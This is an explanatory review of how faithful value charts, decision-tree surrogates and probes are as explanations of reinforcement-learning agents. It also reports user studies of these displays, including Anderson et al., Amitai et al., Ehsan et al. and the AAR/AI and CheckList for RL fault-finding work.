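| Edited layer | Agent's route: probe patterns | Agent's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns, used as a control, produced the long route in about 30% of cases in most columns, so the 56.2% for box routes in the first layer is weaker evidence than it would seem alone. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows also switched to the long route, so the edit had changed the plan and not just the next move.

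In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of another network of this design without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers. The paper calls 59 of them path channels. In these, a high number on a square generally means that the agent or a box will later move from that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

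Taufeeque and colleagues then tried to force a different move by editing the plan. Editing the plans about boxes worked 86.3% of the time with the path channels and 82.5% with probes. Editing the plans about the agent worked 53.2% of the time with the path channels and 20.7% with probes. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan. Such channels help a probe predict the next move, but editing them doesn't change that move.

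The connections between the channels show how the network builds its plan. Some extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls create negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes compete for the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other. The researchers found the same main parts in four other networks they trained separately. They can't yet explain everything the agent does, such as when it switches from one box to another.

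### What a value chart of the same agent would leave out

A chart for the Sokoban agent would have four bars, one for each direction. They wouldn't show which box the agent plans to push to which target, or which routes the network has already rejected. An action tree made from rollouts would show where the boxes end up. But rollouts only run forwards, so the tree would leave out the part of the plan that the network builds backwards from the targets.

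The chart could also suggest a wrong reason for the choice. Every move carries a penalty of 0.1, so an accurate chart shows a shorter route as better, and a reader would naturally conclude that the agent compared the penalties. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the numbers in the path channels fall as a route gets longer. The network usually chooses short routes because it finishes connecting them first.

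They tested this with a box that could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. When they drew both routes in the network's starting memory to within two squares of the target, the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to draw on the longer route and two on the shorter one, it chose the shorter. The six extra moves reduced the reward by at least 0.6 in both cases, so accurate bars would have shown the shorter route as better each time.

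The network has a critic, which shares its memory with the actor. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably estimates the value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network works out the value from the plan, but a reader of the chart would assume the reverse.

Like action values, the path channels contain numbers that the network uses to choose between routes. Those numbers would make a more faithful chart than the critic's estimates, but the bars wouldn't measure reward.

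### Decision trees that imitate a policy

Decision trees, which show the conditions under which an agent picks each action, aren't always faithful either. In 10 of the 27 works that Saulières lists, the tree is the policy itself. These trees are faithful because the policy selects an action by following a path from the root to a leaf. In the other 17, the tree is a surrogate, a second model that imitates an opaque policy. Researchers usually score a surrogate by its fidelity, the percentage of states in which it picks the same action as the original policy.

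In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded the states and actions of trained agents over 1,000 episodes per game and fitted surrogate models to them. For Atari games, the surrogates' inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen. One path in a tree for Ms. Pac-Man leads to action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The leaf at the end of that path covers 76,141 recorded states, and the agent took action 7 in 99.7% of them. A reader can follow this rule without learning what on the screen mattered, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning. The researchers also cut the printed trees to three levels, but the reported scores come from the full trees.

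Two of the trees consist of a single leaf. They imitate agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method, that took the same action at every recorded step. The Ms. Pac-Man agent took action 8 in all 173,506 states, and the RoadRunner agent took action 4 in all 278,159. A single leaf reproduces this behaviour perfectly, so Qian and colleagues rightly treat the result as uninformative about the quality of the surrogates. A developer can learn from it that the agent never responded to anything it saw, but not why, or whether the agent would act differently in states outside the recordings.

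These trees are an extreme case of a general problem with fidelity, which is that a tree can score well by always predicting the most common action. If the delivery robot goes LONG in 90% of the recorded states, a tree with one leaf labelled LONG has 90% fidelity. A fidelity score should therefore be reported with the share of the most common action.

A surrogate with high fidelity can also perform very differently from the agent. For a DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states. Logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features, did so in 73.0%. But the tree earned only 45.6% of the agent's return, while logistic regression earned 198.4%, so it clearly wasn't following the agent's policy.

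Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, although some are harmless and others cause a crash. It is also measured only on states the original agent visited, and a surrogate that makes a few different choices soon reaches other states. If the tree's disagreements were independent across steps, it would match the agent's choice ten times in a row only about 8% of the time.

For this DQN agent, a chart of its action values would be more faithful than the tree, because the agent compares those values when it acts. For an actor-critic agent, both the tree and a chart of the critic's values come from models separate from the actor. The tree already has a score for how well it matches the actor's choices. A chart could also be scored, by the share of states in which its tallest bar belongs to the action the policy prefers.

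### Can an unfaithful display still explain behaviour?

Value displays can be useful even when they ignore the mechanism. Someone deciding whether to follow a robot's recommended route needs to know what will happen on each route, and bars from rollouts show this whatever the network computes. The values can also explain why the agent has a habit. A commuter may take a road out of habit and still be taking it because it is the fastest, if that is how she came to choose it. An actor's habits form in a similar way, because training makes actions with positive advantages more likely. For most people, "this route is shorter" is a more useful explanation of a Sokoban move than an account of 59 channels.

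This defence works as long as training succeeded and the present situation resembles the ones in training. But people often ask for an explanation because an agent has done something strange, and then neither may be true. The account can also be wrong when everything looks normal, as in CoinRun. The trained agent would run past the coin if somebody moved it. Yet in a training level, accurate rollouts would show that going right leads to a coin worth 10, and every training run would fit the mistaken explanation that the agent goes right to get the coin.

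The distinction also matters when repairing an agent. Correcting a greedy Q-learner's estimate for LIFT can change its route, but if an actor-critic agent has finished training, correcting its critic changes only the chart. A display of consequences should therefore be labeled as one, and anyone who presents it as the agent's reason should first test whether the agent chose for that reason.

### Testing a display

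The most direct test is to change only the displayed quantity and see whether the action changes in the way the display implies. A small change may leave the action the same even if the policy uses that quantity. For example, if a programmer lowers the robot's estimate for LIFT from 8 to 7.5, the robot still takes the lift. It is therefore better to try changes of several sizes and, if the policy is stochastic, to measure how the action probabilities respond. Random changes of the same size show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network.

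Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, applied this test to three language models acting as agents. In one task, the models had to navigate a small grid, discovering obstacles as they went. In the other, they shopped on a simulated website. The researchers trained probes to read the values of the possible actions from the models' activations. On the grid, an action's correct value was based on the shortest distance to the goal on the map seen so far. In the shop, it was the average reward over 40 continuations by the same model.

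On the grid, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in at most 1.8% of states. In the shop, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of states, and only the model was right in 8% to 13%. A bar chart of the probe's values would have been fairly accurate, and it would have shown the agents repeatedly choosing actions that didn't have the longest bar.

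Luo and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction that should have changed the values the probe read, but this had little effect on the models' choices. They got more consistent effects, especially in the later layers, with an edit learned from pairs of cases with different values, such as the same grid with a certain square free or blocked. Random edits of the same size didn't have this consistent effect.

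Combining the probe with the second edit raised the number of grids solved out of 100 from 14 to 30 for one model, from 58 to 64 for another and from 59 to 68 for the third. The 6-grid gain could easily be due to chance, but the 16-grid gain is hard to explain that way. Rewards in the shop also rose for all three models.

It is less certain that the models worked out the values themselves. A probe learns from correct answers, so it might calculate some of the values from the map stored in the activations. Luo and colleagues point out that their probes still ranked the moves correctly where a detour was necessary and straight-line distance was misleading. This makes it less likely that the probes calculated some of the values, but doesn't rule it out. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes plans that probes can detect in a language model from plans that change its output when researchers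 replace the activations. Its results suggest that even strong evidence of a plan from probes doesn't generally imply that the plan affects the output.

Researchers who can't edit the network can still test an explanation's predictions in new states, preferably ones where rival explanations predict different actions. In CoinRun, at a wall the agent could pass through, an agent that had learned to stay near the wall would have stopped, while one that had learned to go right would have continued. Watching more runs of ordinary levels couldn't have distinguished the two.

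The delivery robot's reward bars allow a similar test. According to them, the robot chose LONG over SHORT because of collisions in the crowded corridor. If that is right, the robot should switch to SHORT when the building is empty. If it still goes LONG, the network may not be detecting the crowd, or the collision bar may have had nothing to do with the choice. A switch would support the chart's explanation, but a separate model that played no part in the decision could have made the same prediction.

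## Do charts help people understand and predict an agent?

Even an accurate chart of how an agent chose doesn't help people if they misread it. Researchers test displays by asking people to describe an agent, predict its actions or work out which rewards most influence its choices. They also ask people which displays they like and how much they trust the agent. The results depend heavily on which of these a study measures.

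### Describing how an agent chooses

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controls a tank and has to attack one of four objects at each decision. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its friends.

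A control group saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's values. A third saw reward bars for each possible attack, and a fourth saw both displays. After 14 decisions, participants described in writing how the agent chose. They earned 25% for each of four basic ideas they included, with small additions for subtler points and small deductions for errors.

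People who saw reward bars, with or without the maps, wrote better descriptions than people who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). When Anderson and colleagues compared single groups with the control group, only the group with both displays did significantly better (p = 0.005). Bars may still help without the maps, because a comparison of two groups includes only about 60 of the 124 people and can miss an effect that shows up among all of them.

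The bars seem to have helped people most in understanding the agent's goal. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen them. But the tutorial may explain part of this, because it introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", which nearly gives the answer away. Maximising the score was one of the four basic ideas. If half the participants saw bars, this idea alone would have raised the average mark of that half by about 10 percentage points compared with the others. A control group given the same sentence but no bars would show how much the bars themselves contributed.

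### The agent's fear of hitting its friends

The bars also exposed an error in the agent's values. Many attacks on enemies had a large negative bar for damage to friends, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another target. Anderson and colleagues traced this to SARSA, whose values still included penalties for hitting friends at random during training.

Eight people mentioned this excessive fear, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, that would happen about one time in 256. The result is unsurprising because the error was in the values, and people without bars could see only the agent's moves. But about 50 others saw the same bars and didn't mention the fear. Some of them may have noticed it but not written it down, because they were asked only how the agent made its decisions.

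The fear may have affected how the agent played. The participant with the highest mark concluded that the agent attacked the largest bases to take damage, since a tank that survived too long might have only friends left to attack. One could test this by training a second agent with Q-learning, which estimates values as if the agent will make no random moves, and checking whether it chose the same targets.

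### Predicting the next action

Before each decision, the participants also predicted which object the agent would attack. They saw the explanation only after answering, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new situation. If they had seen the reward bars first, they could have added them up to get the answer, because this agent always takes the action with the highest total. No group's predictions improved over the session, and no display was best throughout.

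At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so an explanation could improve predictions only a little. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. At one of these two, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. Some people who had seen both the bars and the maps were right, and their comments suggest that they had learned from the maps to consider the tank's own health.

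On three decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best. On one of these, people in the control group could succeed by assuming that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. Some people with both displays tried to consider everything they had seen and chose wrongly.

With six types of reward and four possible targets, there were 24 reward bars per decision, each with its own saliency maps. Anderson and colleagues found that, at every decision, showing people both the bars and the maps added more time than the sum of what each display added alone. People had eight minutes for most decisions. The group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

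The same group nevertheless wrote the best descriptions. People can draw on everything they learned over 14 decisions to describe an agent, but to predict its action they need to know which consideration will matter most in a particular case.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues saw more accurate predictions in a much simpler task. They showed 81 people three small grid maps and asked whether the agent would go up or down on its way to the goal. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but the participants didn't know which ones. After each person guessed on the first map, the researchers chose the dangerous shape so that the guess was wrong. They kept the same shape dangerous on the next two maps, so people could learn from their mistake.

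After each guess, everyone saw which way the agent went. One group also read a sentence based on the influence predictors, the extra models that estimate how close the agent is to each source of reward. Another saw the average Q-value along each route, and a third saw a heat map of the agent's values.

| Explanation | People | Second map correct | Third map correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
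| Sentence from the influence predictors | 21 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Average Q-values | 21 | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heat map | 19 | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 20 | 75% | 70% | 55% |

Only the difference between giving people the sentences and giving them no explanation was statistically significant. Four more people got both maps right with the sentences than with Q-values (18 versus 14).

The sentences had an advantage in this task because people needed to know which shape was dangerous, and a sentence could name it. A typical Q-value explanation gave an average of 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. From this, people could learn only that the agent preferred the route they had just seen it take. Reward bars with a separate penalty for each shape would have been a fairer comparison. For the more complicated game Crafter, the paper reports how well the predictors matched the agent, but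 not whether they helped people.

### Working out an agent's priorities

Reward bars did better when researchers asked about an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, participants studied agents that drove on a simulated highway or played Ms. Pac-Man. The agents in each game had learned from different rewards. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised or that it had no preference.

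Some participants saw short videos, and others saw still images with reward bars. The researchers also varied the states, showing some people important ones, where the values of the actions differed greatly, and others a random selection. The results cover 127 people for the highway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

The bars improved accuracy in both games (p < 0.02 for the highway game and p < 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man). Showing important states instead of random ones made a significant difference only for the Ms. Pac-Man videos. It may also have helped people judge a highway agent that earned similar rewards for two actions, 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With bars, people judged this agent correctly 55% of the time when shown important states and 44% when shown random ones, though the margins of error overlap. With videos, they were correct 26% of the time for important states and 18%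 for random ones.

The researchers acknowledge that this task suited the bars particularly well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they had judged what each agent preferred partly from its Q-values, and the bars show those same Q-values divided by type of reward. People could often find the expected answer by picking the tallest bar, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted what the agent would do. The agents learned each component separately, as in HRA, so their bars could add up rewards from plans that exclude one another. The highway charts also had no bar for collisions, although the agent lost 3 points for a crash. A person couldn't tell from the bars whether the agent was changing lanes for the reward or to avoid another car.

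Amitai and colleagues asked similar questions about three highway agents. They compared reward bars with COViz, which draws the outcomes of the chosen action and an alternative. In their first study, each of 115 people saw one kind of display. In the second, each of 49 people saw all three displays (COViz, reward bars and a combination of the two), with a different agent for each display.

| Display | Correct answers, first study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study | Correct answers, second study |
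|---|---|---|---|
| Summary without explanations | 31% | 5.4 | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 4.9 | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 | 63% |

In both studies, people did significantly better with the combination than with either display alone. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have helped there, but it can't explain the first study's result.

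According to the paper's description, the combined display showed reward bars for both the chosen action and the alternative, while people who saw only reward bars saw them just for the chosen action. As in the delivery robot example, people need to compare two actions to see which bars matter, so some of the improvement may have come from the second set of bars rather than the video. Testing a group with bars for both actions and no video would settle this.

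The combined display helped here, while Anderson and colleagues' participants struggled with theirs. One likely reason is that people had only six bars to read, for three types of reward and two actions, instead of 24. They could also look at the explanations again while answering questions about the agent's general priorities, whereas Anderson and colleagues' participants had to predict a single action before they saw the explanation for it.

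### Which displays people prefer

In Amitai and colleagues' first study, people who saw no explanations gave the fewest correct answers and the highest satisfaction ratings, though the differences in satisfaction weren't statistically significant. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though they had been most accurate with it. One person called the combination too confusing. In the earlier experiment, reward bars also made people more accurate about the highway agents, but not more confident or satisfied.

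Good ratings are therefore weak evidence that people have understood an agent, so the results for PolicyExplainer are hard to interpret. Its interface shows a row of rectangles for each state, one for every action. Each rectangle's colour represents the action's Q-value, and a border marks the action the agent takes. Users click on that action to ask why the agent takes it, drag from it to another action to ask why the agent doesn't take that one instead, and click on an action's icon to ask when the agent takes it.

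The answers come from the decision tree described earlier, not from the Q-values. For "why", the interface shows the conditions on the tree's path to the chosen action. For "why not", it finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action and shows the conditions for both. For "when", it shows up to three sets of conditions, starting with the one that covers the most states.

In one example, a robot can carry two boxes but always delivers the first before picking up the second. The "why not" answer shows that it picks up a box only when it isn't carrying one. A user learns the rule from this, but not why the robot expects less reward from carrying two boxes. The colours show only that picking up the second box has a slightly lower value.

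Mishra and colleagues asked ten computer science students, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, to compare PolicyExplainer with an earlier system that answers in text. All ten rated PolicyExplainer 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand and for increasing their trust in the agent. The text system's ratings were significantly lower. Students spent an average of 40 seconds on a "why" answer in PolicyExplainer and 98 seconds on one in text, and some gave up on the text.

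However, students decided for themselves when they had understood an answer, and the researchers didn't check by asking them to predict what the agent would do. The study also compared two complete interfaces, so it can't show whether the coloured Q-values helped. Four students said they found the Q-values intuitive. Three HIV researchers who tried the interface liked it, but one suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values.

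Participants in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) also preferred more familiar numbers, rating explanations based on a robot's probability of success above those based on Q-values in every case. The difference was larger among participants who knew little about machine learning. They also preferred explanations that considered an alternative action, while experts preferred explanations without one.

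A 70% chance of success is easy to interpret, while a Q-value of 7 means little to someone who doesn't know how the designer set the rewards and the discount. But the probability covers only success. If the delivery robot arrived 70% of the time by one route and 65% by another, these figures wouldn't show that the first route used three times as much battery power. People may prefer a probability partly because it gives them less to think about.

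### Trust in numbers that people don't understand

In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to unlabeled Q-values. They recruited 96 students from an AI course and 83 online workers with no AI background. The participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food.

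All three robots took the same actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its actions, for example "I will move right". The third displayed its Q-values for the current state. The researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers were or which number belonged to which action.

Participants ranked the robots on five questions. Overall, the robot that gave reasons came first and the one with numbers came last. The students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions (p = 0.011), but found the announcements easier to understand (p = 0.002). The online workers had no clear favourite for intelligence, but preferred the announcements to the numbers on the other four questions. The robots behaved identically, so these differences can only have come from how they presented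 their actions.

Many students took the numbers as a sign of logical calculation and thought they would be useful for finding faults. A few worked out that the robot took the action with the highest number. Some online workers were impressed because the numbers made no sense to them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

The students' faith in the numbers was partly justified, although Ehsan and colleagues call it unwarranted. The robot always took the action with the highest Q-value, so the numbers did determine its actions. But the students were wrong to expect the numbers to explain the robot's faults, because a Q-value doesn't show how the robot arrived at it. Participants gave their highest rankings to the reasons in ordinary language, which played no part in the robot's choice. Those reasons came from a separate model that generates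 what a person might say in the robot's place.

The experiment doesn't show that people trust a properly labelled chart too much. Labels would remove much of the mystery that impressed the online workers, and a caption could warn the students about what the values leave out. Participants also ranked the robots without having to decide whether to rely on one.

*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same experiment, warns that a dishonest designer could exploit this faith by displaying manipulated numbers. To test how well people resist this, researchers could give one group a correct chart and another a chart with false values for the unchosen actions, then have both groups decide whether to follow the agent's recommendation in a series of choices. If the second group followed it as often as the first, even when another action had a higher correct value, their trust would depend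 on the look of the chart rather than on what the agent had learned.

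## Do charts and trees help people find an agent's faults?

People can also use charts and trees to look for an agent's mistakes. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) uses two terms from software testing. A failure is a bad decision that the user can see, and a fault is an error in the agent's reasoning that may lead to one. For example, the delivery robot has a fault if it overestimates how good the lift is, but this leads to a failure only if the robot takes the lift when another route would have been better.

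A team at Oregon State University ran most of the experiments. It usually tested people on its agent for Tug of War, the StarCraft II game in which the agent uses a look-ahead tree to choose purchases.

### After-Action Review for AI

In the team's earlier studies, people had to work out for themselves how to use an explanation, as Dodge, Anderson and colleagues recount in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. The team therefore designed a procedure called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). It adapts the debriefings that the US Army has used since the 1970s to discuss training exercises. A facilitator leads one or more people through seven steps:

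1. The facilitator explains the game and the rules of the review.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. Before a decision, people write down what they think should happen.
4. After watching the decision, they write down what happened.
5. They write down why they think it happened, and then see the agent's explanation.
6. They say what they would change about the agent's decision.
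7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for several decisions, they sum up what they have learned about the agent.

In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) first tried this with 11 students and a tree printed on paper. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, though some found them repetitive. Several students also inferred things that the tree didn't show. One felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, but the agent looks only two waves ahead, so the tree couldn't have shown a long-term plan.

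### What the deeper branches add

In a second study, 22 students followed AAR/AI with an interactive display. Half could explore the tree, including the states the agent predicted. The others saw only the current state and the agent's possible purchases, each with its estimated chance of winning. An agent that doesn't search could provide this information, which is the same as in a bar chart of action values. The agent and the game were the same for everyone.

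The researchers counted the statements about the agent's reasoning that clearly drew on the display:

| Type of statement | Purchases and values only | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a fault, or of something confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people with the full tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 without it. The full tree gives people more to comment on, so some difference in the totals is to be expected.

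All four reports from people without the deeper branches were disagreements with the agent's strategy. Three were complaints that the agent hadn't bought anything, or hadn't spent all its money, at decision 36. The agent won the game at the next decision, so that choice can hardly have done much harm. People with the full tree could also check the agent's predictions against what happened. One noticed, for example, that the agent had wrongly predicted the number of Marines.

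A wrong prediction isn't always a fault, however. Some participants criticised the agent for expecting a purchase that the enemy didn't make. With minimax, the tree shows the enemy reply that the agent considers most damaging, which may not be the most likely. A prediction that breaks the rules of the game is much stronger evidence of a fault.

Deeper branches help only people who look at them. Of the 21 participants whose screen recordings the researchers could analyse, 10 did nothing with the display except move it around and zoom, so they saw only the branches that the designer chose to show at the start.

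### The same tree with and without the procedure

Khanna and colleagues then tested the procedure itself. They recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a course in AI or machine learning. They assigned 33 people to AAR/AI and 32 to a control group by coin toss. They told everyone that the agent would lose the game and asked them to find problems in its reasoning.

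Both groups watched the same replay, which paused at two decisions. They predicted what the agent would buy, watched its decision and then saw the same part of its tree. This part included five of the 20 purchases the agent had considered: the two it rated highest, the two it rated lowest and one from the middle. Participants clicked on anything that looked wrong and described the problem.

Before seeing the tree, the control group only had to say what the agent had done. They could then move around the tree freely. The AAR/AI group also had to say why they thought the agent had done it and what they would change. They answered similar questions about every problem they reported and could label each problem. Once they started on a row of the tree, they had to finish it before moving to another.

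The displayed tree contained ten known faults. Five were in the transition model, which predicts the next state, and five were in the function that estimates the chance of winning. In one state, for example, the top lane had 21 Marines although the agent's buildings there could have produced only four. In another, the agent predicted a win even though one of its bases had no health left.

Participants could earn two points for each fault, one for marking its location and one for describing it correctly. Recall is the share of the 20 available points a person earned. Precision is the number of points earned divided by twice the number of reports. Someone who fully identified two faults in 12 reports would have a recall of 4/20, or 20%, and a precision of 4/24, or 17%.

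| Average per person | AAR/AI | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The difference in recall was highly significant (p < 0.0001), but the difference in precision was only just significant (p = 0.046). The AAR/AI group did better on each of the ten faults, and its average recall was about three times as high as the other group's. Khanna and colleagues write that its members were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

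Because both groups saw the same tree, the improvement must have come from the procedure. The experiment can't show which part helped, though it rules out making predictions, which both groups did. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on both decisions, and the control group might have found more faults if it had been required to spend as long. People who used labels about AI, counting or the game tended to score higher, but they may have understood the faults better to begin with.

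Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the faults on the researchers' list. Most of their reports earned no points, but those reports weren't necessarily all wrong. Reporting the same fault twice or reporting a real problem that wasn't on the list also lowered a person's precision.

The faults were also easier to see than usual. All ten began as the agent's own errors, but people in pilot sessions rarely noticed some of them, so the researchers exaggerated nine. They changed one predicted win into a predicted loss, so buying two Marines instead of one seemed to reduce the chance of winning from over 99% to 0.1%. The 21 Marines were also an exaggeration.

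Khanna and colleagues left only one fault unchanged, a small difference in the predicted number of Marines in the top lane between branches where both players had made the same purchases there. If the paper numbers the faults consistently, this was also the only fault that nobody in the control group found. One fault is not enough to show that the exaggerations mattered, and the researchers saw no pattern linking the size of a change to how many people noticed it. Still, recall might have been lower for both groups with the agent's original tree.

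### Telling six agents apart

People can try to judge which of several agents is better, instead of looking for particular faults. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to rank six agents that played a version of tic-tac-toe on a nine-by-four board, where a player needed four in a row to win.

The researchers trained one agent and made the other five by adding random noise to one layer of its neural network. The network estimated the probabilities of winning, losing and drawing for each of the 36 squares. A square's score was its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. Participants could watch games between any two agents and see one agent's scores in three charts:

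- One chart had a column for each of the agent's decisions, with the scores of all 36 squares in it.
- Another had a small chart on every square of the board, showing how that square's score had changed during the game.
- A third sorted the scores at each decision from best to worst.

The researchers established the correct order with a tournament in which each agent played 5,000 games:

| Agent | Games won out of 5,000 | People who placed it correctly, out of 10 |
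|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,470 | 7 |
| 2 | 3,811 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,712 | 3 |
| 4 | 2,017 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,474 | 4 |
| 6 | 503 | 7 |

Two people ranked all six agents correctly. People placed an average of 2.9 agents correctly, compared with an average of one for a random order. The best and worst agents were the easiest to place, partly because each has a neighbour on only one side, so a small misjudgment is less likely to misplace it.

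Agents 3 and 4 were hard to rank by watching them play each other. Agent 3 won 526 of their 1,000 games, a lead so small that it would take about 1,400 games to distinguish it from an even match. The gap was much larger against agent 5, which agent 3 beat 91% of the time and agent 4 only 59%. But agent 4 had the better record against agent 6. A person's ranking could therefore depend heavily on which games they watched.

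Dodge and colleagues use the results to introduce "explanation resolution". In microscopy, resolution is the shortest distance at which an observer can still see two points as separate. By analogy, an explanation has high resolution if it helps people tell apart agents of nearly equal skill. Researchers can measure this by adding up how many places each agent is from its correct position in a person's ranking. Swapping two neighbouring agents gives an error of 2.

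To show how the calculation works, Dodge and colleagues grouped participants by the charts they had used most. The four who relied mainly on the chart with a column for each decision had an average error of 3.5, and the one who relied mainly on the sorted chart had an error of 4. The researchers stress that this is only a demonstration, since people chose their own charts and the groups are tiny.

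The experiment can't show that the charts helped, because everyone had them and could also see who won. The four people who watched many games and spent less time on each had an average error of 2. Both perfect rankings came from this group. The five who studied fewer games in more detail had an average error of 5.6. The results of the games may therefore have been more useful than the charts. To measure what the charts add, researchers would need a group that watches the same games without them.

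The sorted chart at first misled one participant, who guessed after seeing each agent's first chart that a steep drop from the best to the worst scores was a sign of a good agent. The participant abandoned the idea after comparing the agents over several more decisions. A steep drop means only that the network's estimates for the squares differ greatly, and the estimates may be wrong.

### Searching stored trees for broken rules

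A person can inspect only a small part of a large tree, but a program can check all of it for errors that someone has described in advance. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) presents such a program, CheckList for RL, which adapts a method for testing language software. It stores the agent's trees in a database, and a user writes rules for what should never, or hardly ever, appear in them. The program lists every violation and highlights it in the tree.

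The system supports three types of rule. Some apply to a single state, such as the rule that a player with no building that produces Immortals shouldn't have any Immortals. Others compare a state with the one predicted to follow it, such as the rule that a base can't regain health.

Symmetry rules compare two versions of the same situation. The two lanes of Tug of War work the same way, so swapping everything between them should also swap the agent's predictions. To check this, the program creates a swapped copy of each state and runs the agent's networks on it. These rules can therefore reveal errors in situations that never arose in the recorded games.

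Lam and colleagues tried the system on one game the agent had lost, although it normally won 80% to 90% of its games. The game had 29 decisions, and the trees contained 103,520 predicted transitions from one state to the next. The agent wrongly predicted that the enemy's top base would gain health in 26,540 of these transitions (about 26%), and it made this error at almost every decision. It predicted that its own top base would gain health in 2,403 transitions, which came from only five decisions.

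These counts show how often the error appeared, not how serious it was. Bases start with 2,000 health points, and the rule counted any gain of more than five. One weakness in the transition model can affect thousands of similar branches, so all 26,540 violations may come from a single fault. There is no matching count for games the agent won, as was also true of the team's earlier check of six lost games.

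The timing of an error matters too. The trees contained 663 states in which the agent had an Immortal in the top lane without a building there to produce one. Of these, 611 came from the last decision before the agent lost, when it was probably too late for a better prediction to save the game. The developers suspect that the agent had too little experience with Immortals because it rarely bought them.

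Seven graduate students then tested the system. All had taken a course on reinforcement learning, but none knew the game or the agent. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing rules. They produced 126, which the researchers sorted into three groups:

- 98 were sound, meaning that they followed from the rules of the game.
- 12 described things that are usually true, so a violation would be worth investigating.
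- 16 were unsound, because they rested on a false assumption about the game.

A rule can be sound even if the agent never breaks it, so the 98 sound rules don't represent 98 faults. Many of the rules were variations on one idea. One student who wrote 41 acceptable rules mostly checked the limits of a few quantities, while another wrote only 13 but covered 10 of the 15 kinds of error the researchers identified. Even so, about two thirds of the acceptable rules weren't based on the examples the students had received, and some were of types the researchers hadn't thought of.

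The 16 unsound rules show why someone who knows the game should review a rule before anyone uses it to judge an agent. A program checking an unsound rule could report thousands of violations where the agent is right. If a rule is sound, the developers can run it again on new trees after retraining the agent to see whether the error has become less common.

The method works only if the tree contains states that people can describe, so it can't be used on agents like MuZero that plan with hidden states. It also misses errors that don't break a rule. For example, if the agent predicts that the enemy will buy Marines when Banelings are far more likely, the predicted state may still be legal.

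### Did the fault change the action?

A developer can find out whether an impossible state affected the agent's choice by correcting that state and recomputing the values up to the root, as with the small tree of actions A and B. The number of purchases that changed would measure the damage better than the number of violations.

One can't do this for the exaggerated faults in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers evidently edited the tree after the agent made its choice. The experiment shows that people can spot such errors in a display, but not that the errors led to bad purchases.

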